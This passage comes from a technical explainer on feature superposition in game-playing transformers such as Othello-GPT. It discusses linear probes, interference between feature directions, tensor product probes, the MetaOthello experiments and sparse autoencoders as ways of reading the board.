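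$$D \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}.$$

Noise makes this harder, because noise and interference have to share the same tolerance.

The two guarantees differ greatly at the size of the taxi network. For 4,580 random directions in 1,600 dimensions, with an error below 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, Vompa's formula allows up to 14 features to be active at once, while the construction behind Garg and colleagues' upper bound guarantees accurate readings for every combination of up to 3.

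Vompa's result doesn't cover a combination that someone picks after seeing the directions. It also assumes random directions, whereas training can place related features close together. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas in July", which a reader may have to recognise without the words that usually occur with Christmas.

### Features that occur together

Prieto and colleagues say that a feature is in linear superposition if a linear decoder can recover its value with an $R^2$ of at least $1-\varepsilon$, and in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear decoder can.

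The two features that share a dimension as $h = a_1 - a_2$ are in non-linear superposition. Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear decoder explains exactly half the variance of each, however rare the features are, while the ReLU decoder approaches an $R^2$ of 1 as they become rarer. A threshold on $h$ still detects $a_1$ correctly unless both features are on. Prieto and colleagues define non-linear superposition in terms of linear estimates of a feature's value, so a linear classifier can often read features that meet the definition.

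Linear superposition is possible with more features than dimensions because features may be correlated. Suppose that in the three-feature example, feature 2 is on exactly when feature 3 is. The activation is then

$$h = a_1v_1 + a_2(v_2+v_3) = (a_1,\ 1.6\,a_2),$$

and a reading along $v_1$ recovers $a_1$ exactly. Features 2 and 3 both interfere with it, but their contributions of $0.6$ and $-0.6$ cancel. The data have only two independent quantities, so two dimensions are enough. If feature 2 ever occurs without feature 3, the reading is off by 0.6.

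Interference can also add to the signal. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress and then recover lists of which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage from Wikipedia. The networks gave similar directions to words that often occur together, so "December" raises the reading for "Christmas", which is usually helpful. The months formed a circle, with each month near its neighbours.

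This arrangement appeared mainly when the networks had few dimensions or a penalty on large weights. With 200 dimensions, related words formed clear clusters. With 800, the clusters were weaker, but they came back when Prieto and colleagues added the penalty. So overlap in a trained network doesn't necessarily mean that it has run out of dimensions. The features of a board are correlated too. In chess, a player's king can't be on two squares at once.

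Interference helps only when the test data have the same correlations as the training data. Prieto and colleagues acknowledge that when the correlations differ, the interference no longer lines up properly with the signal.

### When the correlations change

A fitted probe can use correlations between features even when there are enough dimensions to separate them all. In an example with the first two features from earlier, feature 1 is on half the time. In the probe's training data, feature 2 is on in 80% of the cases with feature 1 and 20% of those without it. Each coordinate has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.2.

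The difference of means for feature 1 is

$$v_1 + \sum_{j\neq 1}\big(\mathbb{E}[a_j\mid\text{on}] - \mathbb{E}[a_j\mid\text{off}]\big)\,v_j,$$

which in this case is $v_1 + 0.6v_2 = (1.36,\ 0.48)$. A least-squares fit points along $(1,\ -0.37)$, between $v_1$ and the direction that cancels feature 2. The table compares four readings, each with its threshold halfway between the two class averages in the training data.

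| Reading direction | Accuracy on data like the training data | Accuracy when exactly one of the two features is on |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, (1.36, 0.48) | 92.2% | 60.9% |
| Along $v_1$, (1, 0) | 96.8% | 84.1% |
| Least-squares fit, (1, −0.37) | 98.9% | 94.8% |
| Cancelling feature 2, (1, −0.75) | 97.7% | 97.7% |

The fitted probe is the most accurate on data like its training data because it leaves in some of the interference. Feature 2 still adds 0.31 to its reading, which is evidence for feature 1 as long as the two features usually occur together. When they no longer do, the probe that cancels feature 2 is more accurate. The drop in accuracy is fairly small for the fitted probe and severe for the difference of means. Held-out examples from the same source can't reveal this problem because they have the same correlations.

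Researchers usually can't compare their directions with the true ones, as this example does. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) looked for another way to judge a direction's accuracy. They generated activations from known overlapping directions, computed a difference of means for one feature, and measured its cosine with the true direction. The best indicator of this cosine was the squared distance between the two class means divided by the total variance within the classes. Its rank correlation with the cosine was 0.91, compared with −0.33 for the number of other active features and about zero for the largest overlap between directions.

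Clear separation between classes is thus a good sign, but the experiment seems to have sampled the other features in the same way for both classes. If so, those features could distort the difference of means only by chance. A feature that regularly occurs with the target feature would push the averages further apart, so the separation could improve while the direction got worse.

Stevinson and colleagues provide evidence that interference causes errors in trained networks. They trained small linear networks to identify which of several classes had the most evidence in the input, using fewer dimensions than there were classes to carry the information. They then searched for small changes to the input that would alter the network's answer but not the correct one. If interference is responsible, the most effective change should alter each input in proportion to its direction's overlap with the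 reading for the new class minus its overlap with the reading for the old class. The changes they found had an average cosine of 0.97 with this prediction for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Random changes had a cosine of about 0.

Stevinson and colleagues also found the predicted pattern in image classifiers with a similar built-in bottleneck. They claim only that superposition is sufficient for this kind of vulnerability, and they say that other causes exist. For language models, *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) uses the angles between active features to rank combinations of concepts by how likely a model is to make mistakes on them. It reports that interference predicts these mistakes after controlling for the large-scale structure of the representation. Both papers study the network's own errors, so they don't directly measure how often a researcher's probe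 would be wrong.

The attacks on image classifiers also depend on changing an input by tiny amounts. A network trained on Othello games or taxi routes takes only whole moves as input, so unusual combinations of features have to come from unusual games and routes, or from researchers editing the activations. A fairly natural test would be to apply a probe fitted on random Othello games to championship games, which follow the same rules but tend to have different squares occupied together.

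## Do board features overlap in Othello models?

Nanda counts 128 directions for the board, two for each square, with one separating empty from occupied and the other separating mine from yours. The exact number is 124, because the four centre squares are never empty and don't need the first direction. That is about a quarter of the residual stream's 512 dimensions, so the board alone doesn't force the network to use superposition.

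Other features must share the remaining space. The table gives the number of features that researchers have read from the network or that the network needs for its input and output.

| Feature | Directions needed |
|---|---|
| Each disc is mine or yours | 64 |
| Each square is empty or occupied (centre excluded) | 60 |
| Each disc was flipped by the latest move (corner discs never flip) | 60 |
| The latest move | 60 |
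| Each legal next move | 60 |
| Place in the sequence | 59 |
| Total | 363 |

Even this list fits, with 149 dimensions to spare. A longer list of readable properties wouldn't necessarily need more room, because some properties are weighted sums of others. Take the board before the latest move, labelled from the point of view of the player who made that move. Let $M$ be +1 for "mine", −1 for "yours" and 0 for empty, let $F$ be 1 if the latest move flipped the disc, and let $P$ be 1 if it placed the disc. If nobody has passed, the earlier label is

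$$M_{\text{before}} = -M - 2F - P.$$

A linear probe could read the previous board from the current board, the flips and the latest move, even if the network never stored it separately.

Combinations of squares could fill the residual stream much faster than single squares. Nanda's neuron 1393 detects one pattern of discs that makes C1 legal, and an Othello board has 960 such patterns, counting each playable square, direction and number of enclosed discs separately. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) show in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* that such neurons are common. They fitted decision trees to predict each neuron's activity from the state of the squares, the flips and the latest move. In the sixth layer, trees at most four decisions deep explained more than 70% of the variance in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

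But a neuron's activity stays inside its MLP block, and only its output enters the residual stream. All the neurons that detect a reason for C1 to be legal can add to the same "C1 is legal" direction, so 960 patterns may need only 60 directions in the stream. Nanda still suspected that the network uses superposition, but he didn't consider the matter settled.

### Overlap that follows from the rules

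The rules of Othello make some features likely to overlap. A legal move is always on an empty square, so anything that raises the score for playing C1 is also evidence that C1 is empty. A disc that the opponent has just flipped always counts as "yours", so a difference-of-means direction for flips includes part of the "yours" direction. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) made the flip direction orthogonal to the "yours" direction, which implies that the two overlapped.

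In an informal replication with a 6×6 board and a 256-dimensional network, the empty/occupied directions were nearly perpendicular to the mine/yours directions. The mine/yours directions of different squares overlapped when the squares shared a line, probably because one move often captures the discs on both. The output direction for each move overlapped with the board features that tend to make that move legal. Nobody has checked these results as carefully as the published work.

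This last kind of overlap can mislead a probe. One neuron in the small network detected that F2 was legal because F3 was "yours" and F4 was "mine". When it raised the score for F2, it also shifted the activation towards "E3 is yours" and "D4 is mine". Those two discs would also make F2 legal, along a diagonal, but they may not be on the board. According to the replication, such overlaps cause the fall in probe accuracy in the last layers. However, the features needed only 163 of the 256 dimensions, so the network could have represented them without overlap. The effect is at most small in the full-size network, where the board probes lose only a tenth of a point in the last layer.

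### Erasing a square

If the network stored a second copy of the board along other directions, the board would take up twice as much room. Singh and colleagues tested for such a copy by erasing the directions a probe uses and fitting a new probe to what was left.

They first fitted three-class probes to activations after the sixth layer, which is layer 5 in their numbering because they start from zero. The probes trained on 50,000 games and classified 99.4% of squares correctly in 10,000 others. The three rows of a square's probe give two independent differences, which form the columns of a matrix $D$. Singh and colleagues then set the part of each activation that lies in the plane of these differences to zero:

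$$h' = h - D(D^\top D)^{-1}D^\top h.$$

New probes fitted to the altered activations were right only 33% of the time.

Singh and colleagues describe this as no better than random. That is true only if the three classes count equally, and they don't say how they weighted the classes. Always answering "empty" is right about 46% of the time on ordinary positions, so the 33% figure suggests that they balanced the classes.

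Even with balanced classes, 33% is surprisingly low. If Singh and colleagues erased one square at a time, the activation still contained the other 63, and a weighted sum can count how many of those are occupied, which indicates how far the game has gone. Suppose a square is equally likely to be filled at any move, and the probe predicts "empty" in the first half of the game and "mine" in the second. It would be right in 75% of the cases where the square is empty, 75% of those where it is "mine" and none where it is "yours", for an average of 50%. Perhaps they erased all 64 squares together, which would have removed this information too, or perhaps the new probes had not trained well. Their description is consistent with either explanation.

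If the result holds, that layer has no second set of directions from which a weighted sum can read the board. Singh and colleagues conclude that the board representation is unique, but the test can't establish this. A non-linear decoder might still recover the board. There could also be copies in other layers, or at earlier tokens, from which attention heads can retrieve them.

The test can miss a second linear copy as well. Suppose the network writes the same value $m$ along two perpendicular directions, so the activation contains $mu_1 + mu_2$. If both copies are equally noisy, a fitted probe reads along $u_1 + u_2$, and erasing that direction removes both. A copy survives only if the probe gave more weight to the other one. The drop in accuracy is still evidence about overlap, because it suggests that most of what a weighted sum can read about the board lies along the directions the probe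 found.

### Squares and colours as separate factors

A linear probe has separate weights for "C3 is mine" and "C4 is mine." In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) tested whether these weights have parts in common. Lee and Wattenberg had worked with Nanda on the original mine/yours/empty probes.

Their method uses a 1990 proposal by Paul Smolensky for storing structured objects in a vector. It gives each square a vector $r_s$ and each label (mine, yours or empty, which Lee and colleagues call colours) a vector $f_c$. To record that square $s$ has colour $c$, one multiplies every entry of $r_s$ by every entry of $f_c$, which gives the matrix $r_sf_c^\top$. Adding up these matrices for all 64 squares gives a binding matrix, which stores the whole board:

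$$B = \sum_s r_s f_{y(s)}^\top,$$

where $y(s)$ is the colour of square $s$. To find out whether square $t$ has colour $c$, one multiplies $B$ by both vectors:

$$r_t^\top B f_c = \sum_s (r_t\cdot r_s)\,(f_{y(s)}\cdot f_c).$$

If the square vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, only the term for square $t$ remains, and the result depends only on that square's colour. If two square vectors overlap, each square adds to the other's reading.

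Lee and colleagues don't know the network's binding matrix, or whether it has one, so their probe has to produce one from the activation. It works in three steps:

1. A fitted matrix $A$ turns the activation $h$ into the entries of a binding matrix with $d_r$ rows and $d_f$ columns.
2. The probe computes the score $r_s^\top B f_c$ for every square and colour, using 64 square vectors and 3 colour vectors that it also learns.
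3. Training adjusts $A$ and all the vectors together to predict the true board, as with an ordinary probe.

Every entry of $B$ is a weighted sum of the activation's values, so each score is too. If $a_{jk}$ is the row of $A$ that produces entry $(j,k)$ of $B$, the score for square $s$ and colour $c$ is a reading along

$$\tilde w_{s,c} = \sum_{j,k} r_{s,j}\,f_{c,k}\,a_{jk}.$$

The tensor product probe is still a linear probe of the network, because its learned parts combine into an ordinary probe direction for each pair of square and colour. But all 192 directions must come from 64 square vectors, 3 colour vectors and one shared matrix.

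With $d_r = 64$ and $d_f = 2$, the binding matrix has 128 entries. The restriction then has almost no effect, because each square can have its own row of two numbers, which is enough to distinguish three classes. As expected, the recovered directions match those of separately trained linear probes almost perfectly. With $d_r = 56$, the probe can no longer give every square its own row, but the recovered directions still have high cosine similarity to those of the linear probes. Lee and colleagues used $d_r = 52$ for most of their analysis. That probe has 56,582 weights, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes, and is still about 99% accurate.

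Lee and colleagues' probe reads the whole board through 104 numbers, fewer than the 124 that independent contrasts would need. Its 64 square vectors have only 52 dimensions, so they must overlap, which Lee and colleagues call superposition. But they imposed this limit on the probe. The unrestricted probe reads each square separately from the same activations, so the result doesn't show that the network itself is short of dimensions.

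Lee and colleagues tested whether the ordinary probe's weights could simply be compressed, by keeping only the most important directions of its weight matrix. Keeping 80 directions gave 85% accuracy with about as many weights as the tensor product probe, and keeping 120 gave 99%. They see this as evidence that their probe captures more than low-rank structure. However, the comparison favours the tensor product probe, which uses 104 numbers and had its parts trained for accuracy, while the compressed probe of similar size uses 80 and was not retrained. An ordinary probe trained from the start to use 104 numbers would have been a fairer comparison.

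### Shared structure or crowding

The better evidence for shared structure comes from the square vectors. About 60% of the vectors nearest to a square's vector belong to neighbouring squares on the board, and most of the others belong to squares on the same row, column or diagonal. Lee and colleagues also averaged the cosines for all pairs of squares separated by the same number of rows and the same number of columns, and measured how well these averages predict each pair's cosine.

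| What the probe was trained on | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Othello-GPT's activations, real boards | 0.54 |
| Random vectors for each square and colour, real boards | 0.24 |
| Boards with each square's colour chosen at random | 0.03 |

All three probes reach 99% accuracy on their own data, so accuracy doesn't distinguish them. The 0.03 in the last row is about what chance would produce when fitting 63 averages to 2,016 pairs. The activations in the middle row have no built-in geometry, so the 0.24 must come from correlations between squares in real games and from the probe's bottleneck. Othello-GPT's activations raise the figure well above that.

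The cosines between square vectors need careful interpretation because, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, the factors aren't unique. Stretching all the square vectors along one axis and adjusting $A$ to compensate changes the cosines but leaves every reading the same. The 0.54 therefore doesn't measure how much the square directions overlap inside the network. Comparing it with the other probes helps, since they have the same form, but the recovered directions $\tilde w_{s,c}$ would measure overlap better. Even those are reading directions, which can differ from the directions along which the network stores the squares.

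Lee and colleagues don't claim that the network multiplies square vectors by colour vectors. Their result does show why a list of 192 directions can be a poor description of a board. If the rows of $A$ are perpendicular and equally long, the overlap between two recovered directions is proportional to

$$(r_s\cdot r_t)\,(f_c\cdot f_d).$$

Two neighbouring squares with similar vectors would then overlap in both their mine/yours contrast and their empty/occupied contrast. The two kinds of contrast would stay perpendicular to each other if their colour vectors are perpendicular. Overlap from crowding need not have this pattern. Random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.04 in magnitude, regardless of where the squares are.

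Overlap that reflects the shape of the board would remain in a wider network, as would the overlap between neighbouring bearings in TaxiGPT. Overlap between related squares still causes interference, but it makes the errors more predictable, since a mistake about C3 should tend to come from nearby squares or squares on the same line.

### Two games in one network

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, gave a network a stronger reason to store more features by training it on two games at once. If it kept a separate board for each, the 128 directions would become 256. They used networks of the same shape as Othello-GPT and mixed 20 million sequences from each of two games. One was usually ordinary Othello, which they call Classic, and there were three alternatives:

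- NoMidFlip has the same opening position and the same test for a legal move, but only the two outermost enclosed discs flip. The boards begin to differ when a move encloses three or more discs in a line.
- DelFlank starts from a different position and removes enclosed discs instead of flipping them. A move is legal if it is next to one of the player's own discs.
- Iago has the same rules as Classic, but scrambles which token stands for which square.

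Chawla and colleagues fitted separate linear probes for the two games to the same network. They measured the cosine between matching directions, such as the direction for "C3 is mine" in each game. They then found the rotation of the 512-dimensional space that best aligned one set of directions with the other and measured the cosines again.

| Probes compared | Mean cosine before rotation | Mean cosine after rotation |
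|---|---|---|
| Classic and NoMidFlip | about 0.95 | at most about 0.05 higher |
| Classic and DelFlank | about 0.67 | above 0.90 in most layers |
| Classic and Iago | about 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Randomly shuffled probes | about 0.03 | about 0.68 |

The random value after rotation is high because a rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 free angles, more than the 98,304 weights in a set of 192 probe directions. Chawla and colleagues fitted and tested the rotation on the same directions, so the comparison with 0.68 is essential.

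A rotation preserves the angles within each set of directions, so two sets can be aligned well only if their directions overlap in nearly the same pattern. The 0.98 for Iago therefore suggests that the same overlaps arise even when the tokens are scrambled, as one would expect if the overlaps reflect the structure of the game. But part of the agreement may be trivial. The three directions for a square tend to sum to about zero in any such probe, because the softmax is unaffected by any component they share. If the shuffling broke up these trios, the random value is too low to be a fair baseline.

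Another Iago experiment avoids this problem by using activations instead of probe weights. Chawla and colleagues fitted a single rotation to paired Classic and Iago activations from all layers, then tested it on new sequences. They gave the network a Classic sequence, rotated its activations at one layer, and compared its predictions with the corresponding Iago moves. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 matches a uniform guess over all moves. The score was −2.9 without the rotation and close to 1 when they applied it at any layer except the last.

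The network evidently uses the same arrangement for both boards in Iago, but the two sets of directions are almost perpendicular (cosine 0.03). For Classic and NoMidFlip, the directions are nearly the same, so the second game takes up little extra room.

Chawla and colleagues then tested whether probes from one game could edit the board in the other. To change C3 to "mine", they added a multiple of the "C3 is mine" direction to the activation at all eight layers and counted the errors in the network's new list of legal moves. The other game's probe worked nearly as well as the correct one for both DelFlank and NoMidFlip.

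The DelFlank cosine of 0.67 makes this seem more surprising than it is. A shift of length 1 along a direction with that cosine moves the activation by 0.67 along the intended direction and by 0.74 at right angles to it. If the sideways part has little effect on the output, a somewhat larger shift has the same effect as one along the intended direction. The edits show that the network uses what the two directions have in common, but not that the directions mean exactly the same thing. Chawla and colleagues note that editing every layer at once could hide smaller differences.

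### One sequence, two boards

The meaning of a shared direction becomes unclear when a sequence is legal in both Classic and NoMidFlip but leads to different boards. C3 might be "mine" under one set of rules and "yours" under the other. If the network gives game $g$ probability $P(g)$, and $V_g$ is the set of legal moves in that game, its best forecast for a move $x$ is

$$P(x) = \sum_{g:\,x\in V_g}\frac{P(g)}{|V_g|}.$$

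It therefore needs information about both boards. If C3 had exactly the same direction in both games, a reading along that direction could give only one answer.

Nearly identical directions can still give different readings, but this takes a large shift in the activation. For two directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.95, a shift of about 1 is enough to make both readings equal to 1. Making one reading 1 and the other −1 takes a shift of about 6.3, because the activation has to move along the small difference between the directions. At a cosine of 0.67, a shift of about 2.5 is enough. Separating the directions would therefore help the network on squares whose state often differs between the games.

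In a model trained on two games, a square's directions for the two games seem to differ more when its contents are more likely to differ between the two boards. Chawla and colleagues calculated this probability for each square after a sequence that is legal in both games. It explains 35% of the variance in how dissimilar the square's two directions are at layer 5, 73% at layer 6 and 95% at layer 8. The directions for "empty" are nearly identical, since both games permanently fill a square when someone plays there.

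The network also estimates which game is being played. The MLP block in layer 4 adds a signal on the squares where the boards conflict and almost none elsewhere, and one attention head in layer 5 passes it on. Chawla and colleagues tested this mechanism on moves that are legal in only one of the games. Classic's share of the probability on these moves was normally 0.48. Pushing the mechanism towards Classic raised it to 0.68, and pushing it towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 0.01. Because this information is partly separate from the board, a reading of C3 doesn't show which rules the network will apply.

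With Classic and DelFlank, the network usually doesn't need to represent both boards for long. Among 20 million random DelFlank sequences, about 19,500 are still legal in Classic at move 5, and about 19 at move 10. After that, a sequence that is legal in both games almost certainly comes from Classic.

On such sequences, the Classic probes at layer 5 read the Classic board with about 99% accuracy, but the DelFlank probes read the DelFlank board with only about 67%. The DelFlank probes are accurate on ordinary DelFlank games, so a researcher who had tested them only on those would wrongly trust their output here, much as the superposition objection predicts. But the network seems to have largely stopped computing the DelFlank board, so overlapping directions are probably not the main cause of the low accuracy. When Chawla and colleagues pushed the activation towards DelFlank at layer 2, the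 accuracy of the layer 5 probes rose from 67.1% to 77.4%, which suggests that at least part of the missing information was absent from the original layer 5 activations.

These results come from one trained network for each pair of games, with both games equally common in training. If the second game were rarer, its directions might be less accurate, or it might have no directions of its own.

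## Sparse autoencoders as another way to read the board

A researcher must choose the labels for every probe, and the first Othello probes failed because the labels were wrong. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels because it only learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary.

Researchers proposed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as an answer to superposition. If only a few of a network's overlapping features are active at a time, the dictionary an SAE learns might consist of the network's own features. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) describes dictionary learning as a way to "attack superposition" and uses Othello-GPT as its test case.

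### Encoder, decoder and loss

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, give the standard form. An encoder turns the activation $h$ into a list of non-negative numbers, one for each entry in the dictionary:

$$f(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(h - b_d) + b_e\big).$$

A decoder then rebuilds the activation from them:

$$\hat h = W_d f(h) + b_d = b_d + \sum_i f_i(h)\,d_i.$$

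The direction $d_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W_d$, and researchers call each entry an SAE feature. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the active entries:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\|h - \hat h\|_2 + \lambda\,\|f(h)\|_1\Big].$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Every $d_i$ has length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking the entries and lengthening the directions. For activations with 512 dimensions, Karvonen and colleagues used dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 features.

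The penalty also makes active entries smaller than an accurate reconstruction needs. Gated SAEs reduce this problem by computing whether a feature is active separately from how strongly it is active. Karvonen and colleagues' remedy, p-annealing, replaces the sum of the entries with $\sum_i f_i^{\,p}$ and lowers $p$ from 1 to 0.2 during training, which brings the penalty closer to a count of active features.

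Each entry of $f$ is a weighted sum of the activation's values plus a constant, with negative results set to zero. A researcher who classifies a square with one SAE feature is therefore using a linear probe trained without labels. Interference affects it just as it affects a probe trained with labels, and the limits that Garg, Kleinberg and Peng proved for threshold readings also apply.

### Why the penalty favours groups of squares

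Suppose two features with perpendicular unit directions $v_1$ and $v_2$ are both on with value 1. An SAE with one entry for each feature has a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single entry along $(v_1+v_2)/\sqrt2$ with value $\sqrt2$ reconstructs the same activation with a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. For $k$ such features, combining them into one entry reduces the penalty from $k\lambda$ to $\sqrt k\,\lambda$.

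This works even if the features vary independently, as long as the dictionary has an entry for every combination. For example, if a network gives each of the three states of each square its own perpendicular direction, all four dictionaries in the table rebuild the board perfectly.

| Squares per SAE feature | SAE features needed | Active at once | Penalty, as a multiple of $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
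| 1 | 192 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 288 | 32 | 45.3 |
| 4 | 1,296 | 16 | 32 |
| 8 | 52,488 | 8 | 22.6 |

A dictionary of 4,096 features has room for features that represent groups of four squares, and these incur half the sparsity penalty of single-square features. An SAE can therefore reach a very low loss without any feature that matches a single square, even though every square has its own direction in the network.

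### Nine features out of 180

In *Studying the benefits and limitations of sparse auto-encoders for compositional reasoning tasks*, Girit and Rezaei (2023) made an early attempt to apply SAEs to Othello, and they call their work an initial analysis. In an informal experiment in early 2024, researchers trained an SAE with 1,024 features on the sixth layer of an Othello network and searched, with discouraging results, for single features that indicated whether a square was empty, mine or yours.

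Their criterion was an AUROC above 0.9. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen position with the property gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Linear probes met the criterion for 180 of the 192 combinations of square and state, all except those for the four centre squares. SAE features met it for nine, and all nine only distinguished empty squares from occupied ones. The best feature for a disc's owner scored 0.86 and was for a corner, where discs never flip.

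Even the nine are less impressive than they look, because the move number alone predicts well whether a square is empty. If a square is equally likely to be filled on any move of the game, ranking positions from earliest to latest gives an AUROC of 5/6, or 0.83.

The network's poor quality was one of several explanations other researchers offered for the low count, but it probably wasn't the main cause. The network did make illegal moves 5% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the original Othello-GPT, and linear probes got 10% of its squares wrong. But another group trained SAEs on the original network and reported very similar results.

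The choice of layer mattered more. Late layers mostly need to represent which moves are legal, so features for single squares might be easier to find earlier. The count rose from 9 to 33 after the researchers moved to earlier layers and stopped sharing weights between the encoder and decoder.

A third explanation was the sparsity penalty, which favours combinations such as "A and B" over A alone. One feature in the first SAE fits this well, as it was most active when five neighbouring squares in a line all held white discs. If the explanation is right, combining several SAE features should identify squares that no single feature can.

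### Combining features

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale. They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game, using the original Othello-GPT and a chess network of the same shape. They collected all the activations after the sixth layer, at points where White was about to move.

Their first score, coverage, looks for single features. It treats an SAE feature as "on" when its value exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum, and uses it to predict a property of the board, such as "my knight is on f3". For a set $\mathcal{G}$ of properties, coverage is the average F1 score of the best feature for each:

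$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\max_{i,\,t} F_1(i, t;\, g).$$

Their second score, board reconstruction, uses many features together:

1. On one set of positions, they list every property that is present at least 95% of the time when a given SAE feature is on.
2. On new positions, they predict that a property is present if any feature with that property on its list is on.
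3. They compare the predicted board with the true one and compute the F1 score.

Consider a chess feature that is on only when a white pawn is on e4 and a white knight is on f3. It has poor coverage of the knight, because the knight is often on f3 without that pawn. But whenever the feature is on, it is good evidence for both pieces.

| Score | Best SAE, random weights | Best SAE, trained network | Linear probe |
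|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The SAE features together contain most of the board, as the third explanation predicted, but they reconstruct it less accurately than the probes do. If precision and recall are both 95%, the reconstruction of a position with 32 discs misses 1.6 discs on average and includes 1.6 that shouldn't be there.

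The chess scores sensibly leave out pieces still on their starting squares. An SAE trained after the first layer scores 0.01 on reconstruction without those pieces but 0.52 with them, mostly because the place in the transcript indicates how many pieces have moved. The best chess scores are less certain than the table suggests, because an appendix to the same paper gives 0.67 for reconstruction and 0.41 for coverage without explaining the difference.

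The Othello coverage score is probably too low. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) point out in *From States to Dynamics* that the scoring method ignores empty squares but still divides by all 192 combinations, so coverage can't exceed 128/192, or 0.667. If this applies to the 0.52 in the table, the average F1 score of the best features is 0.78.

The score for the random network suggests it does apply. An SAE feature that is always on has an F1 score of $2p/(1+p)$ for a property present in a fraction $p$ of positions. Each player holds about 27% of the squares on average, so this feature would score about 0.43. Two thirds of that is 0.28, close to the 0.27 in the table. The linear probe's 0.99 can't be on the same scale, so the gap between single SAE features and probes is smaller than it seems.

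Karvonen and colleagues also tested more abstract chess properties, including pins, where a piece can't move without exposing its king; forks, where one piece attacks several others at once; and en passant, a pawn capture that is legal for only one move.

| Property | Linear probe | Best single SAE feature | Many SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| En passant is legal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| The player can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
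| There is a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| There is a pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

No SAE score in the full list is higher than the probe's. The gap is clearest for whether the player can give check, which a linear probe reads well but no SAE feature tracks. The SAE score of 0.54 for this property is barely above the 0.52 for an SAE trained on a random network. A feature that is always on would also score 0.52 if a check were available in about 35% of positions.

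### Claims that SAEs separate features better

In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) argue that SAEs find more distinct features than linear probes, especially for properties that combine several simpler ones. Using ten SAEs with different random starting weights, they mapped which squares the best features classified in each layer of an Othello network. Corners and edges stood out in the first layer, and central squares in the second and fourth.

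The map for the probes shows how many MLP neurons had weights similar to the probe's "mine" direction for each square, and it was more scattered. It describes the network's neurons and doesn't measure how well the probe separates squares. The probe has a direction for every square by design, so the two maps don't compare the methods fairly.

Du and colleagues also report SAE features for stability, meaning that a disc can't be flipped for the rest of the game. These were most common in layers 2 to 4, and the best had an AUROC of 0.95, for a corner. Corner discs are always stable, so "stable" there just means "occupied", and predicting from the move number alone could give an AUROC of about 0.83, already above the 0.8 that Du and colleagues required. They acknowledge that the features varied between SAEs and might reflect arrangements of edge and corner discs rather than stability itself.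 They don't report a probe trained to read stability, so the result can't show that SAEs find something probes miss.

A University of California thesis gives a clearer picture of what SAE features represent. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained a six-layer network with 128 dimensions on 6×6 Othello. Zhang's SAEs had 8,192 features each but used a different loss:

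$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{next move}} + \lambda\,\|f(h)\|_0.$$

The first term is the network's prediction loss when the SAE's output replaces the activation, and the second counts the active features. The SAE doesn't have to rebuild the activation accurately as long as the network still predicts the right moves. Counting active features favours groups more strongly than summing their activations does, because one feature for a group of four squares then adds a quarter as much to the loss as four single-square features.

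To find out what each SAE feature responds to, Zhang fitted decision trees to about 700 yes-or-no facts about the game. A tree counted as a nearly perfect explanation if its predictions of when the feature was active had an F1 score above 0.99. The facts include who holds each square, so a tree would need only one question to explain a feature for a single square.

| After layer | SAE features explained almost perfectly | Squares a linear probe reads correctly |
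|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.8% | 79.0% |
| 5 | 10.2% | 98.0% |
| 6 | 6.8% | 96.8% |

Many of the simple features in early layers track whether a particular square has been played. By the fifth layer, the probe reads the board almost perfectly, but few SAE features can be explained simply in terms of squares.

Zhang argues that the unexplained features reflect the network's own representation rather than poor SAE training, because putting the SAE into the network lowers its accuracy by at most 0.33 percentage points. This small drop makes poor training less likely, but several different dictionaries could preserve the same moves. The SAE might group squares together because doing so requires fewer active features, even if the network stores the squares separately.

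### Detecting illegal moves

Cao and colleagues used both methods to look for broken rules instead of board positions. They took legal games, replaced one move with an illegal one, and read Othello-GPT's activation at that move, after the sixth layer. The illegal moves were of three kinds:

- a disc on an occupied square;
- a disc on an empty square that encloses no opposing discs, whichever player makes the move;
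- a move that would be legal only for the other player.

A linear probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89.0% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.94. A second probe, which also had to identify the kind of violation, was right 77.6% of the time. Moves to occupied squares were the hardest for it to identify, although a person could spot them by checking whether the square was full. Legal games never repeat a move, so training may not have required the network to recognise repeated moves.

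The probes need examples of illegal moves, so Cao and colleagues also built a detector that doesn't. It measures how far the activation moves between one token and the next:

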